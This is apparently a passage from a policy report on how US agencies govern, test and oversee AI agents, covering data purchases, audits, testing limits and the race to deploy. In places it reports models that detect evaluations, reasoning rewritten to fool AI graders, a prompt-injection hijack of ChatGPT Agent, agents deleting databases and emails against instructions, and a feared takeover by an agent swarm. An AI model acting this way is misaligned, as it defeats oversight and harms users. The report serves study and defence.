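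Agencies have argued that they don't need a warrant for data they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring one. The National Security Agency later acknowledged that it buys some records of Americans' internet traffic without a warrant. The main foreign-intelligence surveillance law focuses on intercepting communications and compelling companies to provide them, so an ordinary purchase can fall outside it. Pentagon intelligence rules also treat information the public can buy as publicly available, but they still limit how staff collect, keep and use information about Americans.

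These rules were less worrying when people had to do the analysis. Suppose an agency buys a day's location records for a million phones, and an analyst needs 10 minutes to work out where one person slept, worked and worshipped. Covering everyone would take about 21,000 analysts working eight hours each. If an AI system could do it for one cent a person, the total cost would be $10,000. The agency would buy the same data either way, but it could afford to profile everyone only with the AI system.

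Officials can reply that foreign spies and companies can buy the same records, so a ban would put only the US government at a disadvantage. That argument is reasonable for a search focused on a foreign agent, but weaker for profiling everyone, because a foreign company can't arrest Americans or put them on a watch list. In 2024, the House passed a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never passed it. A promise to obey the law therefore doesn't settle whether an agency may use AI on bought data. OpenAI's March clause is useful because it goes further and explicitly mentions such data.

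### International rules and the European exemption

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. An expert group has been working on possible elements of an agreement. Much of its draft follows a two-part approach, which would prohibit weapons that can't comply with the law of war and regulate the rest. The group was due to finish its work by the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

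The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, but such a vote does not bind anyone. The United States has long argued that the existing law of war is sufficient, while supporters of a treaty want binding rules before these weapons become common. Even if negotiators agreed on a text, countries would have to turn it into a treaty and join it. A treaty that the main military powers refused to join could still set a standard, but it would not directly restrict their weapons.

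The EU's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law in force, leaves this gap open. It exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work, partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. If an army later gives an exempt system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies to that use. The act also covers a model sold for both civilian and military purposes, except for its exclusively military uses. It exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, so it doesn't cover many research agents either.

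### What about agents that aren't weapons?

Existing law applies to software agents, but most of it regulates how people use them rather than how much the agents may decide on their own.

| Use | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? | Main other limits |
|---|---|---|
| A drone selects and strikes radars | Yes, usually with senior review | The law of war |
| Maven proposes a target to an officer | Not to the advice itself | The law of war, which binds the officer |
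| An agent attacks an enemy's network | No | The law of war if the effects amount to an attack, and rules on cyber operations |
| An agent profiles people from bought data | No | The Constitution, privacy law and intelligence guidelines |
| An agent drafts an office memo | No | Rules on security, privacy and records |

The largest gap in Directive 3000.09 concerns network attacks. The directive would require senior officials to review a drone that chooses which radar to strike, but it wouldn't require that review for an AI agent that decides how to shut down a power station. An agent like those the Army wants for ECHOTRIBBLE could damage equipment that civilians rely on. Commanders still need authority for such an operation, and the Pentagon must notify Congress of certain sensitive ones within 48 hours. But those rules mainly cover the operation, and notifying Congress afterward can't stop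 it.

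## How are the systems tested before and after they enter use?

Even with legal authority to use an agent, a commander needs to know how it will behave. Testers can find this out for narrow jobs under fixed conditions, but nobody has published a proven way to do it for groups of agents that pick their own sources, remember earlier missions and pass work to one another. The Pentagon nevertheless launched Agent Network in June 2026, promising "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

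*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence today's testing methods can justify. It draws on 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and on interviews with about a dozen experts. The practices depend on eight assumptions about the system being tested, and AI agents weaken all eight. The researchers inferred this from how agents work and did not test any military system.

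### Why agents are harder to test than ordinary software

A tester can usually check a payroll program with one salary from each tax band, plus those at the edges, because the program treats all salaries within a band alike. An AI agent's tasks are harder to group this way. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that assigns military units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, and also reassigning the main force's screening unit an hour before that force goes into action. Both proposals are unit transfers, so a tester who checks one transfer as a sample of the rest could miss the one that leaves the main force exposed.

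An agent chooses some of its own inputs. Suppose a tester wants to know how bad weather affects an agent that tracks ships. In the storm scenario, the agent may consult different sensors than it did in calm conditions. If its map of the ships gets worse, the tester can't easily tell whether the weather or the choice of sensors caused the decline.

Test results can also go out of date. A supplier's new model may respond differently to the same instructions, and an agent with a memory can change even if nobody updates it. For example, when one naval officer relieves another, the agent might pass on its own guesses and the sensor records without distinguishing them. The software version is the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the old results valid, but it would remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

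A group of agents can have faults that none of its members has. In another of the researchers' scenarios, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound, but the plans make conflicting assumptions about where the troops will be and when, so the fault appears only when someone combines them. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. The attacker combined the models on purpose, so the 43% figure is not an estimate for a military system, but testing the models separately would have missed the danger.

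Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The models did better with transcripts of agents' tasks than with ordinary chats. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but if it behaves better than it would in real use, the results will look too good. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the tests, and researchers discovered the higher emissions by measuring them on the road. Testers likewise need to compare agents' behaviour in tests with records from real use.

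### How much do 300 clean runs show?

Even when an agent doesn't change and can't recognise a test, testers need many runs to rule out rare failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time has roughly a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 runs without a failure, so 300 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate that testers can't rule out at this confidence level is three divided by the number of clean runs.

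| Runs without a failure | Failure rates ruled out | Failures still plausible in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above 9.5% | Up to about 9,500 |
| 300 | Above 1% | Up to about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | Up to about 100 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | Up to about 10 |

One failure in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Programs can run thousands of simulations overnight, but exercises with people take much longer. A team working 40 hours a week would need 30 weeks to complete 300 four-hour planning exercises.

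The calculation also assumes that each run is an independent sample of the conditions the agent will meet. This can be wrong, because an agent may always fail some tasks and always succeed on others, as METR found. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the agent's result never varies within a scenario. If they see 300 runs without a failure, they still have only 30 independent results, and can rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. An enemy makes this worse by looking for situations the testers left out.

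Testers may also have to start again when an agency adopts a new model. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to give staff the most advanced models without delay. An agency that does this could easily have good evidence about the previous model but not about the one its staff are using.

### What would a sound test contain?

Richard and colleagues recommend building an assurance case, which consists of a claim about what must be true of the system, evidence from what testers observed, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim in real use. They consider the argument the weakest part for agents. An agency might show that its agent for assigning units made no dangerous transfers in 3,000 simulations, but it would still have to explain why the simulations resemble a war.

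They conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command". The methods are more likely to support a narrower claim, for instance that the agent can recommend, but not order, transfers among support units in one theatre using approved data sources. Makers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car. Such limits are harder to set in war because the enemy will try to push the agent outside them.

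Testers should judge the full sequence of steps an agent takes, since a good final answer can hide a forbidden search or an irreversible action. People can't read the records of thousands of runs, so developers often have another language model grade them. However, Richard and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and colleagues in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use AI graders to find cases worth a closer look, but not to certify an agent.

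For the unit-assigning agent, the other tests before use might include:

- repeating the same scenario with the same starting memory, to measure how much the recommendations vary by chance
- changing only the memory, to find out which stored items alter the agent's behaviour
- planting known errors in the messages between agents, to see which agents catch them and which pass them on
- attacking the complete group of agents, rather than each one separately
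- trying to get past fixed rules in the surrounding software, such as a block on moving a screening unit without a commander's approval

Testing continues once the agent is in use. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the system that passed and periodically give it a sample of the real inputs. If the working agent's answers drift from the copy's, its accumulated memory may have changed its behaviour. The drift might be an improvement, so a person has to examine it. Richard and colleagues also want someone to be responsible for each remaining uncertainty, and each approval to expire under specified conditions. A new model, tool or subagent could trigger a new test, as could a measured change in behaviour.

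Their list leaves out the people who supervise the agent, because testing people requires different methods. But the researchers warn that when officers approve nearly every recommendation, the system in effect makes the decisions. An agency could check for this by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation into an exercise and counting how many officers reject it.

Many of the proposed methods come from recent papers that are not yet peer-reviewed, and nobody has validated them for military command. Classified programmes may have solved problems that remain unsolved in public research. The paper is therefore more useful as a list of questions to ask about an agent than as a procedure for proving it safe.

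### The October 2026 audit

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Pentagon's safeguards. The review describes "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which grew out of ethical principles it adopted in February 2020. In May 2021, the deputy secretary of defense set six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, the development and purchase of those systems, checks on their requirements, cooperation with partners and allies, and a trained workforce.

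The tenets have little legal force. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ, review director Alissa Czyz explains that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. According to GAO, the January 2026 strategy also redefined Responsible AI to mean using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses.

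GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the military services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and KJZZ report the main answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified risks, and four had not |
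| Requirements aligned with the tenets | Four said theirs were not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, and three did not know |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set one up in guidance or begun to |

A team that looks for risks will usually find some, so the six projects with known risks are not necessarily the most worrying. The four that found none may have simple systems or may not have looked hard enough. The answers on requirements are harder to excuse, because testers check a system against its requirements. If nobody writes down that operators must be able to recognise a failing system, nobody is likely to test whether they can.

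Czyz notes that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty about monitoring. But monitoring is much easier to build in early than to add later. If an agent doesn't record its sources from the start, an investigator can't use its records to trace where a false claim came from.

Two practical obstacles affect the systems that most need testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

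### What can ten projects show?

Pentagon officials counted 378 AI projects in February 2026, and EconoTimes reports that they thought the true total was probably higher. Ten projects are less than 3% of that count, and GAO warns that its findings do not apply to the whole department.

Even a random sample of ten projects would give only a rough estimate of how common a problem is. If four of ten randomly chosen projects had requirements that did not match the tenets, the share in the whole department could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. GAO's sample was not random, so even that range doesn't apply. The survey still shows that gaps exist in several parts of the armed forces, and Congress doesn't need a precise rate to ask how those ten projects will fix them.

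The survey also predates the Pentagon's January strategy, so it can't show whether the strategy has made testing better or worse. It ran from June to August 2025, although GAO updated its project descriptions through March 2026.

GAO's findings about the Responsible AI Division, a central office, don't depend on the sample. The division is supposed to help the rest of the department with assessment, testing and monitoring. It received permission in 2023 to fill ten posts but had filled three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while their parent office reorganised. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026.

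A council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The council is meeting again, but it had no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October and did not answer NPR's question about when it would. Eight days is too short to fill seven posts, but writing a charter is a much smaller job. Neither change would require anyone to test a particular agent, so the Pentagon could satisfy GAO and still have the gaps that the survey found.

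GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) found that the Pentagon and three other agencies did not systematically collect lessons from buying AI. An office that discovers a useful testing clause therefore has no regular way to pass it on, and the next office may leave it out. The Pentagon agreed to fix this as well.

### A smaller independent testing office

The Pentagon has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that judges whether major weapons work under realistic conditions. The services have their own test teams, but those teams belong to the organisations that want the weapons, so Congress created the office to provide an outside check.

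In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff from 94 to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

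Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) cites anonymous sources who gave another reason, that the cuts were partly a response to the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, Trump's missile-defence project. Both explanations may be true, since the office could have had some redundant work and also annoyed the leaders whose project it wanted to test.

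Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports on a GAO audit of the results. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after hardly changing for several years. Some were removed for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, often outside their expertise. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for buying weapons. GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, though it did not identify any that had.

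The office may never examine many AI agents. The law requires it to approve test plans for programmes that cost more than $525 million to develop or $3 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. The Army's two awards for Project Griffin, its trial of agents that respond to network intrusions, total $2.6 million. Cost is a reasonable guide to the importance of a fighter jet but a poor one for software, because an agent that costs little can have access to an expensive network.

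Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the office removed its annual reports from public view, including ones that had been online for years. Readers now need a Pentagon identity card to see them. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of US weaknesses. That danger is plausible, but the Pentagon could have withheld sensitive passages and kept the rest public. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation, and the law still requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress.

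These cuts make it harder to fix the shortage of technical staff that national security practitioners complained about. Hegseth has said he wants to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations. That may work for a simple drone, which troops can try and send back. The trade-off is worse for an agent whose rare failures appear only after thousands of uses.

### Guidance and safety reviews in science

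In October 2026, the Department of Energy published Genesis Agent Skills, a free package of guidance and workflows for its researchers' AI coding tools. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that a team led from the Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories developed it. The package covers AI safety, the evaluation and monitoring of agents, data handling, and systems with several agents.

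A researcher can ask a coding tool in plain language to check a program's safety, and the tool uses the relevant instructions in the package. This could spread good practice quickly, because a small laboratory gets the same checklist as a large one. Anyone can inspect the package and suggest improvements. But the package only guides the AI tool and doesn't test it, and the tool may apply the instructions badly. The department could measure the benefit by planting known faults in a set of programs and comparing how many the tool finds with and without the package.

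Physical experiments are subject to stricter rules that predate AI agents. A federal worker-safety regulation requires the contractors that run the department's laboratories to identify and control hazards, and the department can penalise those that don't. The department's general safety policy has five steps: define the work, analyse its hazards, set controls, do the work within those controls, and learn from the results.

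An agent that chooses its next experiment overnight disrupts the first step, because nobody has defined that experiment in advance. Reviewing each experiment separately would remove most of the agent's speed advantage. A laboratory can instead approve a range of experiments, with a fixed list of chemicals and limits on volume and temperature, and require a new review before the agent goes outside that range.

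The department's particle accelerators already work in a similar way. Each has an approved safety envelope, a set of limits within which operators may run the machine, and a change that might take it outside those limits needs a separate safety evaluation. An AI system could tune the beam freely inside the envelope. The limits protect people and equipment even if the AI makes poor choices, but they don't prevent false discoveries.

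### Who tests the models from outside?

Agencies that buy a frontier model rarely know everything its developer knows about it. Two government institutes try to reduce that gap. Britain's AI Security Institute built the simulated networks that recent models broke into. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department.

Outside testers can find faults that developers miss. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with hidden instructions could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving CAISI's report.

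Neither institute can generally force a company to hand over an unreleased model. They depend on agreements, which developers have reason to sign, since the institutes offer free expertise and sometimes knowledge of secret threats. But a company that expects a bad result can delay or limit access. The early-access arrangement that Trump ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary. The institutes can test open-weight models without permission because they can download them.

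Even after a thorough evaluation of a model, the military would have much left to test. Richard and colleagues distinguish the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system, which includes other agents and the people who use them. If CAISI established that a model resists most hidden instructions, the Pentagon would still have to test whether an agent with its own tools and memory resists them on a military network, and whether officers notice when it follows one.

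### What binds and what is voluntary?

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that skips an outside review it agreed to does not break the law. The accord may work mainly through publicity, since the heads of the largest AI companies signed it alongside the president and would find it awkward to withdraw.

| Check | Who has to comply | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Independent approval of test plans | The Pentagon's most expensive programmes | Law |
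| Testing under Trump's June memorandum | National security agencies | Presidential order, which a president can change |
| Senior review of certain autonomous weapons | The armed forces | Pentagon policy, with waivers |
| Responsible AI tenets | All parts of the Pentagon | Memo |
| Control of laboratory hazards | Contractors that run the Energy Department's laboratories | Federal regulation, with penalties |
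| Evaluation by CAISI or the British institute | Developers that agree to it | Voluntary |
| Outside reviews under the White House accord | Companies that signed | Voluntary |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document attempts to make them misbehave. This can produce evidence useful to any customer, but the act exempts military systems, so it doesn't require an army to test the agent it builds from such a model.

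A voluntary promise can also have some legal effect in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could act against a company that advertised outside reviews that never took place. It would have a much weaker case against a company that arranged a superficial review and described it accurately.

The value of the accord's reviews depends on who chooses the reviewers, what they can examine and whether they can publish a bad result. Timing is just as important. A review that covered only products about to go on sale would have missed the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release that model.

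## Does waiting carry more risk than deploying?

Testing an agent takes time, and the Pentagon's leaders regard lost time as a danger in itself. "Speed wins; speed dominates," Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX in January 2026. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own account of the speech, reports that he promised to treat barriers in test and evaluation as operational risks. He also set up a team that can waive any requirement Congress hasn't written into law. A retired general, several researchers and the heads of the largest AI laboratories warn that haste can do more damage than delay. Whether waiting is riskier depends on the use, because a six-month delay to a network's defences can do far more harm than a six-month delay to a memo-writing tool.

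### The case for speed

Officials who favour fast deployment usually start by arguing that rivals will use AI anyway. Brandon Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, said in October that hostile actors may use AI to do harm whatever rules Washington adopts, so defenders need the same technology. "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears," he said, according to MeriTalk. The argument is most convincing in cyber defence, where attackers won't wait for defenders to finish testing.

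In April 2026, the Army explored the problem in a wargame with executives from 14 technology companies. In the scenario, set in 2027, an adversary's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that Lieutenant General Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, concluded that telling staff to "patch faster" is unrealistic. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said "We have to move faster" in the Army's own account, DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

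The wargame is weak evidence for autonomy. Its scenario assumed that people would be too slow, some of the executives could profit from selling the remedy, and a discussion can't show whether agents would have stopped the attack. The British tests on a hardened network support Pugh's premise better.

Hegseth also argues that armed forces learn by using AI. In the Department of War's January strategy (2026), he tells staff to "weaponize learning speed" by giving operators AI, collecting feedback within days and updating systems faster than an enemy can adapt. He wants new models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release.

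He has a point, because no test range includes everything an agent will encounter in service. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in only by searching the records of past runs. But use quickly reveals only frequent faults, and an agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks may first fail during a war. Learning from use also requires records, and some of the projects GAO examined had no settled plans for monitoring.

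In research, waiting delays discoveries. "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time," Darío Gil, head of the Genesis Mission, said in April, according to Liu. In MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026), he says the United States spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that Genesis should double what this money yields within a decade. If the yield is worth $1 trillion a year today and grows steadily until it doubles, starting six months late would cost about $480 billion over the ten years.

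That would be a great loss, but nobody proposes to hold back the whole programme. Testing one laboratory's agent delays only the work that depends on that agent. Gil himself told FedScoop that Genesis is "limited by funding."

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) but acknowledges that delay can also lead to deaths. He recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If a treatment would save 10,000 people a year, having it six months earlier would save 5,000 more. But finding a drug candidate six months sooner with AI saves no additional lives if the drug then waits six extra months for a clinical trial.

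### The case for restraint

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, led Project Maven in its early years. He and Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, wrote the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. They recall that the Pentagon's early AI failed where the data were dirtiest, the testing was inadequate and the stakes were highest. An armed force that skips testing may therefore become weaker, because it might not discover a fault until an enemy exploits it. Shanahan and Reiner think the United States could gain a lasting advantage by testing better than its rivals.

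Failures can also slow adoption. Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood, in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, describe an agent that deleted a start-up's live database despite explicit instructions, and another that kept deleting a Meta safety researcher's emails until she ran to her computer to stop it. The three work for a think tank that supports Trump's agenda and want agencies to adopt agents quickly. They cite CAISI's statement that security concerns "hinder adoption today". If so, good security standards would speed up adoption.

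In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers similarly consider risk management a precondition for progress. They point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy for decades. High construction costs also held it back, but a major AI accident could still easily turn the public against harmless uses of AI too.

Deploying an autonomous system can cause harm that can't be undone, such as a missile launch or the escape of a virus from a laboratory, whereas an agency that has waited too long can usually still deploy the system. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example when a patient dies before a treatment arrives or spies steal secrets from an unprotected network. The risk of irreversible harm from deployment is therefore a good reason to wait only if the benefits will still be available later.

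### The laboratory heads' call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower improvement of frontier models. He wrote that AI had been accelerating its own development since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how dangerous a swarm of agents could be. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has unusual access to the technology, but he gives no calculation to support this forecast.

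Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the faults researchers need to study. He argues that an extra year or two of such research could now greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue throughout. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies.

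OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August, and it announced a broader pause in late September after another incident. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic is running a 14-day version of a "speed limit" on AI that builds its successors. These measures fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

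Trump refused to slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters the day after the essay appeared, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He suggested that winning would help with the risks, and later called the companies' concerns "a hoax". His former AI czar, David Sacks, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hamper newer rivals. He said companies face large liability claims if their products enable a damaging attack, and that any company frightened by its own models can slow down without permission.

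Amodei's warning could be correct even if it serves his own interests. His rivals' support doesn't prove it, though, because rules that burden newcomers would help every large company that endorsed the call.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law, including compulsory risk assessments, audits and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that people outside Anthropic received the proposal coldly. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their Senate majority at 56 to 44, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump.

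### When is haste the best reply?

Trump's remark treats AI as a race, and a simple game can show when racing makes sense. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to test a new system or rush it into service. Four quantities matter to each country:

- *a* is its gain from being the only one to rush.
- *b* is its loss from being the only one to test.
- *c* is the expected damage to itself from its own untested system.
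- *s* is the expected damage to it from the other country's untested system.

If both countries test, both get 0. In the table, *a* and *b* are 10, *c* is 4 and *s* is 2, and the US result is listed first.

| | China tests | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The US tests | 0, 0 | −12, 6 |
| The US rushes | 6, −12 | −6, −6 |

If China tests, the United States gains 6 by rushing and 0 by testing. If China rushes, the United States loses 6 by rushing and 12 by testing. It does better by rushing either way, and so does China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both rush and lose 6 each, although neither would have lost anything if both had tested.

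More generally, if its rival tests, a country does best to rush when *a* is larger than *c*, and if its rival rushes, it does best to rush when *b* is larger than *c*. *s* makes no difference, because a country can't reduce the other's accidents by changing its own choice. Each country also ignores the damage its own accidents do to the other.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *c* | Best reply to testing | Best reply to rushing |
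|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner takes all | 10 | 10 | 4 | Rush | Rush |
| A lead brings little, but falling behind is dangerous | 2 | 10 | 4 | Test | Rush |
| Untested systems do great damage to their owner | 10 | 10 | 12 | Test | Test |

In the second situation, each country wants to match its rival and rushes only if it expects the other to, so reliable inspections could be enough to stop both. When the winner takes all, each would gain by secretly breaking an agreement, so they would need penalties as well as inspections. In the third situation, each country should test even if its rival rushes. Shanahan and Reiner's argument works best there. Sacks's advice to slow down alone also works best there, because a company has little reason to follow it if it would lose more from falling behind than from its own accidents.

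"Whoever wins AI wins" assumes that being first brings a lasting advantage in every use of AI. That could be right for a system powerful enough to stop anyone else from catching up. It is much less plausible for an office assistant or a model that recognises trucks, where a lead may last only months. The game-theory model of this race also leaves out head starts. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on testing and still be first.

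### How far has China got?

The United States has a large lead in resources but perhaps only a small one in models. Egan and colleagues report that US private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, almost 12 times China's, and that the United States houses about 74% of the world's computing power. However, *Genesis* (Dans, 2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had practically closed. Dans adds that China produced 28.7% of the world's AI publications in 2024 and is funding AI for science, so Gil has reason to take Chinese competition seriously.

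None of these figures measures military use. China's procurement documents show interest in AI for surveillance, and in October 2025 Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that could drive itself using DeepSeek's model. Chinese researchers also claimed that a DeepSeek-based planning system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. This is good evidence that China intends to use military AI, but not that its units rely on these systems or that the systems work in combat.

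Chinese military experts also have doubts. In 2024, Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The experts writing in them worried about poor military data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing, much as American officers do. Many also thought China was behind the United States. The articles predate today's agents, and experts may exaggerate a weakness to win funding, but the articles give little support to the idea that China has already solved these problems.

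Hegseth's own strategy also says that two decades of operations have given the United States combat data that no other military can replicate. China has not fought a major war since 1979, though it could obtain some data from Russia if the exchange that journalists reported goes ahead.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that rivals will adopt military AI, but not the claim that the Pentagon has no time to test. Rushing could even make the race harder to win, because Chinese officers who think they are behind may cut their own testing if they see the Pentagon do so. The United States would then face more untested Chinese systems without being any further ahead.

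An agreement would be difficult. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Washington has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither side would learn from it whether the other tests its systems.

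### What does six months of testing cost?

Even without a rival, an agency has to weigh the benefit lost to delay against the harm that testing prevents. Suppose six months of testing means losing 5 units of benefit, and an accident would do 1,000 units of harm. Testing is worth the delay if it cuts the chance of an accident by more than 5 ÷ 1,000, or half a percentage point. Lowering the chance from 2% to 1% would prevent 10 units of expected harm, which is more than the 5 lost. If the chance was 0.4% to begin with, even eliminating it would prevent only 4 units, so testing would not be worth the delay.

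Pugh's argument can change this result. Suppose the untested agent would protect a network, and going without it for six months raises the chance of a break-in that causes a 1,000-unit loss by 3 percentage points. This adds 30 units to the expected loss from delay, bringing the total to 35.

| Cost of an accident | Cut in its chance needed if delay costs 5 | Cut needed if delay costs 35 |
|---|---|---|
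| 10 | 50 percentage points | Testing can't pay |
| 100 | 5 points | 35 points |
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 100,000 | 0.005 points | 0.035 points |

The severity of an accident therefore matters more than almost anything else. If a mistake causes a loss of 10 units, an agency should usually deploy and fix problems as they appear, but if it causes a loss of 100,000, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies the delay.

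The hard part is estimating the chance of an accident. Suppose an agency will use an agent 10,000 times, with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each time. The total chance is about 1%, so testing that halves it would just break even at a cost of 5 units. But confirming such a low failure rate would take about 3 million runs without a failure. Testers therefore have to look for faults that could cause such a rare disaster and fix them, rather than simply count failures.

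The example also assumes that the agency gets no benefit for six months. The agency could often get some benefit by letting the agent advise while people make the decisions, or by deploying it first where mistakes would do little harm. Either would reduce what the agency loses by waiting and produce some of the experience that Hegseth wants.

### Which uses should wait?

An agency can deploy AI faster for some uses than for others. It can sort uses by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, how easily people can check the output, and how much time they have.

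| Use | Severity | Can it be undone? | Can people check it? | Time available | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
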